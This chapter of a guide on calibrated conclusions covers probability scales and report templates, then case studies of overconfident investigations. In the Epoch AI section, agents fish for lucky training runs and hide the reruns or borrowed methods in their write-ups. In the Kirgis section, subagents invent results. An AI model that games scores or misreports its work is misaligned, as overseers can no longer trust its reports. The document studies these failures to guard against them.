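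## Writing the conclusion so that its confidence is understood

Even a well-calibrated agent can mislead readers, because they disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to fix the meanings in advance.

### Three official scales

US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) divides probabilities into seven bands, with two sets of terms:

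| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts must also explain how much confidence they have in the basis for a major judgment. This analytic confidence depends on things like the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the topic. They may express it as a level, such as "high confidence", but they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For example, an analyst could write "A drone very likely caused the fire. Our confidence in this judgment is moderate, because it depends on one witness", but not "We have moderate confidence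 that a drone very likely caused the fire".

The British system is similar. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), also has seven probability ranges, but leaves gaps between them. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what makes the judgment uncertain and, where appropriate, how they could strengthen it.

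The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask report authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. Report authors use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, which readers shouldn't interpret as probabilities. If they can also estimate a probability, they may use a likelihood term instead, normally only when confidence is at least high. The likelihood ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is both "likely" (66–100%) and "very likely" (90–100%).

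The same probability can therefore get different words, or none. For the IPCC, this table uses the narrowest of the main terms:

| Probability | US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | unlikely | realistic possibility | about as likely as not |
| 50% | roughly even chance | no term | about as likely as not |
| 85% | very likely | highly likely | likely |
| 93% | very likely | no term | very likely |
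| 97% | almost certain | almost certain | very likely |

None of these scales has a boundary at 94.4%, the newsroom's threshold for confirming a caption. In the US system, "very likely" covers both 81%, which is far below the threshold, and 94.9%, which meets it. An editor who reads only the words can't tell whether the agent met the threshold.

### The case for a second scale

A probability alone doesn't show an editor whether to wait for more evidence. Suppose two agents each report a 70% probability that a drone caused the depot fire. The first knows that the fire service will publish its findings tomorrow, so the editor should probably wait. The second has learned that bulldozers have cleared the site and that no records survive, so the editor has little reason to wait.

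*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) argues that "confidence" mixes up three things readers may need to know: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how far new information could change it. In classical decision theory, reliability doesn't directly affect the best choice once the probability is fixed. But the paper argues that reliability matters ethically and politically, since many people think a government shouldn't cause harm without concrete evidence.

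One of their examples is a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that it was part of a weapons programme ("Of course it is"). But he could give that judgment only "with low confidence", because the CIA hadn't found the other parts of such a programme. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was still years from producing weapons-grade material, so there was time to learn more.

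Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their distinctions on 223 national security professionals, who read about three proposed operations, including a hostage rescue. Each description gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. It also described the evidence, the disagreement among analysts, and whether further study could change the estimate. The researchers varied each of these at random.

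All of them affected the answers. Whether further study could change the estimate had at least twice as much effect on willingness to delay as on any other response. When further study was unlikely to help, average support for delay was 4.3 out of 7 if the analysts agreed and 5.0 if they didn't. When it could help, support was 5.2 or 5.3 whether or not they agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, so a single grade would usually have lost information. The experiments show that people can tell the three kinds apart and respond to them, but not that this improves their decisions.

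### The case against it

ODNI (2024) released a critical study of confidence levels by the National Intelligence University, with information up to April 2019. According to the study, analysts had received no clear definition of the levels. All agencies gave the most weight to source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers were confused when one sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level, and the 2015 rule against this didn't end the confusion.

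Another of the study's objections is that the same factors determine both grades. For example, better sources usually justify both a more extreme probability and more confidence in it. The study presents as nonsensical an invented case in which analysts judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but have low confidence in that judgment.

That looks a lot like what Hayden told Bush. A high probability with low confidence can make sense if the probability comes from general knowledge, such as an account's record of posting true captions, and not from evidence about the case. But readers won't understand this from the words "low confidence", so the agent has to explain where the probability comes from.

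The IPCC's scales have drawn similar criticism. *Confident, likely, or both* describes complaints that authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remained unclear.

An earlier American trial gives some evidence about what readers want. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began adding percentages to some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. According to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), the agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most respondents favoured the percentages, but few liked the letters. That July the DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main products.

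The percentages lasted at least until August 1977, and probably about two years longer in some form. Marchio thinks one important reason they ended was that the officials who had pushed for them left. Some analysts also worried that percentages looked more precise than the evidence justified. Interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, published in 1977, found little demand for numerical scales.

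The survey is weak evidence because its response rate was only 17%. The letters also graded only the sources, so their failure doesn't show that readers would reject an explanation of what could change a judgment. It seems best for an investigating agent to skip the grade and write that explanation. This keeps the information Friedman and Zeckhauser consider important without requiring readers to know what "moderate" means.

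### How readers interpret words and numbers

One reader may take "likely" to mean a probability of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* explains that readers also tend to understate high probabilities and overstate low ones when they translate words into numbers.

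A table of definitions helps little if people don't look at it. In an earlier online survey on the IPCC's terms, participants opened the linked table only one time in eight. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of presenting the US definitions. They showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. Some participants saw only the words. Others could click to open a table, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

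The researchers measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range and the official one shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, a score of 53%. The average score was 32% with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. The other two formats made no substantial difference.

This measure can be harsh. Someone who answered 10–12% would be entirely within the official range but score only 13%. For this reason, *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analysed the data with a more lenient measure, and brackets still worked better.

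Another approach is to choose numerical ranges that match how people already use probability words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood scales built this way better than the official US, UK and IPCC ones. That would help an agency that has to use words, but an agent can print the number.

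In survey experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), national security professionals were less willing to support risky actions when they were given numerical probabilities. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. "There is a chance that the video is genuine" may sound like advice to take it seriously, even if the agent means 10%. An agent that wants to make a recommendation should put it in a separate sentence.

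Stating probabilities as numbers had mixed effects on forecasters' credibility. When a forecaster had given an event a low probability, using a number helped their credibility if the event happened but hurt it if it didn't. For high probabilities, using a number made no difference.

These experiments used statements by human experts or forecasters. Readers may react differently to the same words from an AI agent, especially if they already trust or distrust such agents. A newsroom could test this by asking its editors what probability they infer from the wording of an agent's reports. It could also have the harness look up the word in a fixed table after the agent gives a number, so that the word and the number always match.

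### What rounding loses

The usual objection to percentages is that nobody can judge world events so finely. Forecasting tournaments provide a test. The Good Judgment Project collected 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, all as percentages. Researchers later replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider band and measured how much the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts, increased on average:

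| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The seven US bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562% |

The averages for the best forecasters look extreme partly because their scores were often close to zero, so even a small error raised them by a large percentage. The median increase was 1.7% with seven bands, 55% with three and 142% with two. Using seven bands therefore barely reduced accuracy for most of these forecasters, while using two or three reduced it a lot.

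A precise figure is more useful when the agent is well calibrated. If an agent is right 81% of the time when it says 98%, correcting the figure matters far more than choosing between "98%" and "almost certain". If the agent is calibrated, rounding can still change a decision near a threshold, so it should report the percentage, with a range if the estimate is rough.

### A template for the report

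ODNI asks analysts to put their main message first, separate information from assumptions, discuss plausible alternatives, and name developments that would change their judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues call for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each finding. An investigating agent also needs to report how its search ended:

| Part of the report | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement it checked, and its verdict |
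| Probability | A percentage for the whole claim and for each link |
| Basis | The main evidence, its origins, and any assumptions |
| Weakest link | The link most likely to be false |
| Rivals considered | Other explanations and their probabilities |
| Searched without result | What it looked for, where, and how likely the search was to find it |
| Why the search stopped | Whether it met the standard, ran out of leads or ran out of budget |
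| What would change the conclusion | Specific evidence, and how much it would matter |

The separate probabilities follow the IPCC guidance, which tells authors to evaluate and report a finding separately if it depends on another. The agent should also say which probabilities assume that the earlier links hold, because an editor needs to know this to multiply them correctly.

Assumptions need the same care. PHIA wants analysts to distinguish judgments based on available information from those that depend entirely on assumptions. For example, if the agent assumes the depot operator's clock was accurate, it should say what would follow if the clock was wrong.

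"There is no evidence that the video is old" can mean that the agent didn't look, or that it ran a search that finds 70% of recycled videos and found nothing. A reader could also take it to mean that someone has proved the video is new. The agent should write "not checked" in the first case and "searched, not found" in the second, and include the search's 70% detection rate. It should write "shown to be false" only if it has evidence against a claim, such as a reliably dated copy from 2020 of a video that is claimed to be new.

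The conclusion should state just as plainly why the agent stopped. "Investigation complete" could mean that the evidence reached 94.4% or that the agent had used all 40 searches. If it ran out of searches, more searching might still settle the question. If it ran out of leads, the editor may need to telephone someone instead of giving the agent a larger budget.

### The depot conclusion, badly and well

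Take the run from earlier in which the agent stopped after 24 searches with the cause unresolved. A bad report might read:

> After an extensive investigation, we assess with moderate confidence that the video likely shows a drone strike on the depot on 3 March. There is no evidence that the footage is old. Reports of missile debris remain unconfirmed.

This puts a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and uses a single "likely" to cover four links. It doesn't mention that the agent failed to meet the newsroom's standard, or that the report of missile debris came from the depot's own operator. "Unconfirmed" applies equally well to the drone.

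A better report starts with the verdict:

> We have not confirmed the caption. The probability that it is true is 70%, and we confirm captions only above 94.4%. We have referred the video to an editor.

It then gives the four links. Each probability assumes that the links above it hold, and multiplying them gives the 70%.

| Link | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The footage is authentic | 99% | Original file from the person who filmed it |
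| It shows the depot | 99% | Tanks, rail siding and a patched roof match satellite images |
| It dates from 3 March | 99% | Burn marks appear between 2 and 4 March; the operator dates the fire to 3 March |
| A drone caused the fire | 72% | One news story, which cites the fire service; we haven't seen the original statement |

The rest can be short:

> The cause is the least certain link. If the first three links hold, there is a 22% probability that the cause was missile debris, which the operator's statement mentions, a 4% probability that it was an accident, and a 2% probability that it was something else. We searched for older copies of the video and found none, but this kind of search finds only about 70% of recycled videos. Flight-tracking data showed nothing relevant, but small drones rarely appear in it. We could not find the fire service's statement on its website. We stopped after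 24 of our 40 searches because we ran out of leads. The fire service's report, or an identified drone or missile part from the site, could change this conclusion.

When the links are set out separately, the editor can see how much further evidence would help. A verified drone part, with the likelihood ratio of 19 used earlier, would raise the probability of a drone from 72% to 98% and the probability of the whole caption to 95%, just enough to confirm it. If the editor had only a reporter's word for the part, with a ratio of 6.1, the caption's probability would reach 91% and the newsroom still couldn't confirm it.

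## Cases of premature and overconfident conclusions

Official inquiries give the fullest record of how people reached wrong conclusions, because investigators can read internal messages and question the people who wrote them. AI agents leave a similar record in their logs. In most of the cases here, someone had evidence against the conclusion but explained it away or didn't pass it on.

### Curveball and the 2002 estimate on Iraq

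In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Less than two years earlier, they had written only that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they couldn't confirm it. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, traces the change largely to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories for making biological weapons.

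Curveball's story reached Washington in almost 100 reports, all through a foreign intelligence service that wouldn't let the Americans question him. Three other sources had each supplied one report on mobile factories. The CIA had judged one of these sources a fabricator, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had issued a warning about him in May 2002. But the DIA never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

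The estimate cited multiple sources, which hid how much depended on Curveball. It also called him "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think they had found him reliable.

There was evidence against Curveball before the war. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile trailers used. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still tended to believe much of what he said. A CIA division chief said that an official from the service handling Curveball warned him over lunch that autumn that Curveball might be making things up. CIA officers argued about Curveball at a heated meeting in December, and the weapons analysts who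 trusted him prevailed. The commission found no evidence that these doubts reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he used Curveball's story at the United Nations in February 2003.

Analysts also explained away the failure to find any factories. One CIA memo argued that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the factories were "well hidden". A failed search can suggest that the factories are well hidden if they exist, but it can't make their existence more likely. Even if inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding factories that existed, their failure would lower the probability that there were any from 50% to 44%.

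The error then spread to other judgments. The commission calls building one assessment on another without carrying forward the earlier one's uncertainty "layering". Chemical weapons analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a programme, until Curveball's reports about biological weapons reversed that shift. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding one kind of weapon, it was probably hiding the other.

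That reasoning is sound if the analyst accounts for doubt about the biological weapons. Suppose Iraq was 90% likely to have chemical weapons if it had biological ones, and 30% likely if it didn't. With a 90% chance of biological weapons, the chance of chemical weapons is 84%. If doubts about Curveball lower the chance of biological weapons to 40%, the chance of chemical weapons falls to 54%. An analyst who treats the biological weapons as certain will report 90% in both cases.

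After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons and found no evidence of mobile factories. The CIA recalled Curveball's reports in May 2004. The first failure was in checking the source. The defence officials who distributed his reports thought of themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe him, but the analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible.

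### Analysts who changed their finding

CIA analysts were among those who exposed Curveball. In May 2003 the agency announced the discovery of two trailers in Iraq that it thought were probably his mobile factories. Curveball looked at photos of them and said he recognised some of the components. A team of analysts went to Iraq that summer to investigate.

The people Curveball had named as colleagues denied knowing about any such project, and its supposed designers had never heard of him. He had said his office began the secret programme in 1995, but his supervisors told the analysts that he lost his job there that year. He had also claimed to have been present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998, but his family said he was abroad at the time.

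At the end of October 2003, the analysts told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false". Other analysts and senior managers at the CIA still supported Curveball. Most of the analysts changed their minds in January 2004, when travel records confirmed that he had been out of the country. The CIA finally questioned him in March, and he couldn't explain the wall.

The team succeeded because it checked details that could prove him wrong, such as where he worked and when he travelled. The CIA could hardly have interviewed his supervisors in Baghdad before the war, but it already had the pictures of the wall.

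The CIA recalled the false information about seven months after the team's report. Some of the delay was political, but managers also wanted to question Curveball themselves before disowning him. It was reasonable for the CIA to wait for better evidence, but it should have attached a warning to his reports in the meantime. An agent's harness could mark a source as disputed as soon as a serious doubt appears, and flag every conclusion that depends on that source while the agent investigates further.

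### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched its database for a match. On 19 March its examiners identified the print as that of a lawyer in Oregon. They could instead have reported an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

The lawyer's print was unusually similar to the one on the bag. A large database makes such coincidences more likely. If one person in 50 million has a print this similar, a search of 40 million innocent people's prints has a 55% chance of turning up at least one such print. The FBI then learned that the lawyer was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, though neither fact helped show whose finger had touched the bag.

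The prints also differed in ways that should have worried the examiners. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006) found that the examiners had reasoned in a circle, letting the lawyer's print influence which features they saw in the print on the bag. They also relied on extremely small details and explained the differences inadequately. For example, they attributed one part that didn't match to a "double touch", in which someone had touched the bag twice in the same place.

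One excuse like this can be reasonable, but several together should make an examiner suspicious. Suppose each difference would appear in 20% of comparisons between prints from the same finger, and in 90% of comparisons between similar prints from different fingers. Three independent differences are then about 91 times as probable if the prints come from different fingers than if they come from the same one. An examiner who explains away each difference separately will miss this combined effect.

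On 13 April the Spanish police reported that they had compared the prints and found no match. The FBI didn't re-examine the print in response, but took enlarged charts of the two prints to a meeting in Madrid on 21 April to defend its identification. On 6 May, after journalists began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested the lawyer as a material witness. An expert for the defence examined the prints and also declared a match, according to slides by Gische, an FBI fingerprint examiner.

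On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man. The lawyer was released the next day, after two weeks in detention, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

The FBI failed to respond properly to contrary evidence. The inspector general found that neither poor image quality nor the lack of access to the original evidence had contributed to the error, so the FBI could have avoided it with the evidence it had. Fox News quotes the inspector general's view that the lawyer's religion probably made examiners more reluctant to reconsider.

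The defence expert's agreement shows why a second opinion can be weak evidence. People who compare the same two prints can be fooled by the same resemblance, especially if they already know the first examiner's answer. A safer check would be to have a new examiner mark the features of the print on the bag before seeing any prints to compare it with.

The Spanish police are the better model. They knew the FBI was certain, but they didn't accept its answer. They kept investigating for five more weeks, until they found a better match.

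### The online search for the Boston bombers

Two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Users of the discussion site Reddit set up a forum to look for the bombers in photographs of the crowd, and began picking out people with bags. On 18 April the *New York Post* put two innocent spectators on its front page and reported that investigators were looking for them.

That evening the FBI published pictures of its two suspects. Some users thought one suspect looked like a student who had been missing for a month. During the night, people claimed on Twitter that police had named the student over their radio, and several journalists repeated the claim. Nobody had evidence that he had been at the marathon. Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic* later looked for the source of the claim and found no sign of the student's name in the police recordings.

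By the next morning, police had identified the suspects as two brothers with no connection to the student, but his family had already received abusive messages. Reddit's general manager apologised a few days later. Law-enforcement officials told the *Washington Post* that the FBI had released its pictures partly to protect people whom the internet and the media were wrongly accusing.

The users had set no standard of proof. If the photographs showed 500 people with suitable bags, and two of them were the bombers, each person had a 0.4% chance of being a bomber based on the bag alone. Another clue that was ten times as likely to be found for a bomber as for an innocent person would raise that chance only to about 4%.

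That was still enough to justify sending a photograph to the FBI, which had asked the public for pictures and video. A private tip does little harm if it's wrong, and the FBI could check it against evidence the public didn't have. Naming someone in public could do serious harm, so it needed a far higher probability, but the users treated the two actions as if they needed the same evidence.

### A chatbot and a photograph from Gaza

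In August 2025, people on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, where a photograph of a starving child came from. Grok said it was taken in Yemen in 2018. The news agency AFP reported that its own photographer had taken it in Gaza City on 2 August 2025.

Grok probably confused the AFP picture with a well-known photograph of a starving girl in Yemen. The two images had similar subjects, but AFP had published its picture with the date and place, so anyone who traced it to the agency could have identified it correctly. When a user challenged Grok, it replied that it based its answers on verified sources.

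Grok eventually admitted the mistake, but when people asked again the next day, it repeated that the photograph came from Yemen. By then, a French member of parliament who had posted the picture had been accused of spreading disinformation.

Grok mistakenly treated a resemblance as an identification when it tried to trace the photograph to its origin. Because of its assurance about verified sources, users couldn't tell the difference. The correction didn't last either, much as American analysts went back to using a report from a man already known to be a fabricator. An agent that checks images for many users needs to keep a shared record of its corrections and consult it before answering.

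This case involved one photograph and an old version of Grok, so it is weak evidence of how often current chatbots make such mistakes. But it shows that a chatbot can be wrong about an image even when the correct answer is public, and that asking it whether it is sure may only lead it to give more assurance.

### Epoch AI's research test

An agent can also mislead people by leaving out how it got a result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way to train language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips, with no internet access. Epoch AI compared the agents' methods with SDPO, a recent method invented by humans that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes.

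Each agent reported a new method that improved on the starting point. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. But it made training much slower, and when the researchers allowed for this and excluded gains outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method produced no real improvement.

The agents inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest results. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. An agent makes the same mistake when it searches until some of the evidence looks good and reports only that part.

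Both agents recognised in their reasoning that repeating the runs would inflate their reported scores, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

When Owen and Bye examined the agents' work, they found no outright falsehoods in the write-ups, but neither agent disclosed that its method did little, came from earlier work, or both. Someone who checked each sentence for accuracy could therefore have approved a misleading report. Lowering the agents' stated confidence wouldn't have fixed this, because readers needed to know about the reruns.

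Newer models had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by adapting part of SDPO, which it had probably seen in training. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the agent had searched the code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main innovation.

The agents failed at the reporting step. It isn't clear whether they meant to deceive anyone, and the test covered only one kind of fabrication. The practical lesson is to have an investigating agent's harness attach the number of attempts to every result, so that the agent can't leave it out.

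### Two research papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work.

In one case, the agent was investigating how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike the kind it was designed for. When its first attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from trying only a few of the many possible detectors.

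The agent had considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Most of its experiments used artificial changes to the data. A failed experiment, like a search that finds nothing, is weak evidence if it was unlikely to detect the effect.

The agent's own reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, had spotted the problem. It objected that a negative result for "six hand-designed statistics" didn't show that no advantage existed. No such review recommended acceptance in either project. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers.

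The human experts gave the detector paper 1 out of 6. One of them called the step from a few failed attempts to a claim of general impossibility "a huge leap". The other paper, about the personalities that language models adopt, got 2 out of 6. In that project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

The agents' mistake was deciding to stop exploring. A bigger budget wouldn't obviously have helped, since both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and still hadn't run large enough experiments.

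The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions, which may have influenced their grades. The instructions also gave the agents no option to abstain from writing a paper. An agent that has to submit one after every idea has failed may well write that the problem can't be solved.

The agents did correct some of their errors. At one point a new experiment seemed to overturn the detector agent's negative result, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subagents misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent caught it every time. The agents seemed better at checking a specific claim against a record than at responding to criticism that required them to start again.

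*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives some reason to doubt that criticism alone will prevent overclaiming. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system that asks agents whether they have dismissed a whole class of methods after a single run. That is the right question, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly responded to similar criticism by adding caveats. A harness could go further and reject a claim that something doesn't exist unless the agent estimates how likely its tests were to find it if it existed.

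### Warning signs and checks

These cases can't show how often confident conclusions are wrong. Inquiries and news reports concentrate on failures, and a correct fingerprint match rarely leads to an inquiry. Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. chose their tasks before seeing the results, but one invention and two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate.

The same warning signs also appear in investigations that reach the right answer. Suppose 5% of conclusions are wrong, and a warning sign appears in 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. A conclusion with that sign has only about a 14% chance of being wrong, which is a reason to run another check but not to reverse the conclusion.

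Hindsight makes the missed evidence look clearer than it was. The commission acknowledged this about its own work, calling "20/20 hindsight" an "occupational hazard". The wall stands out to anyone who knows that Curveball was lying, but in 2001 it was one awkward detail in a large file, and analysts knew that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before. The checks in this table might have caught the errors, but this isn't certain.

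| Case | Failed step | Warning sign | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq estimate | Vetting the source and carrying doubts forward | "Multiple" sources, but almost all the detail came from one | Recalculate every dependent judgment without that source |
| Madrid fingerprint | Responding to contrary evidence | The Spanish police found no match | A new examination by someone who doesn't know the first result |
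| Boston suspects | Setting a standard of proof | Nobody could trace the name to a police recording | Send tips privately, and require direct evidence before naming anyone |
| Gaza photograph | Tracing the image to its origin | The answer relied on resemblance to an older picture | Find the photographer and the first publication |
| Epoch AI's test | Reporting how the agent got its result | Many nearly identical runs | Log every run, then test the final method again |
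| Rejected research papers | Deciding when to stop exploring | Repeated rejections, with most of the budget unspent | Estimate whether each failed test could have detected a real effect |
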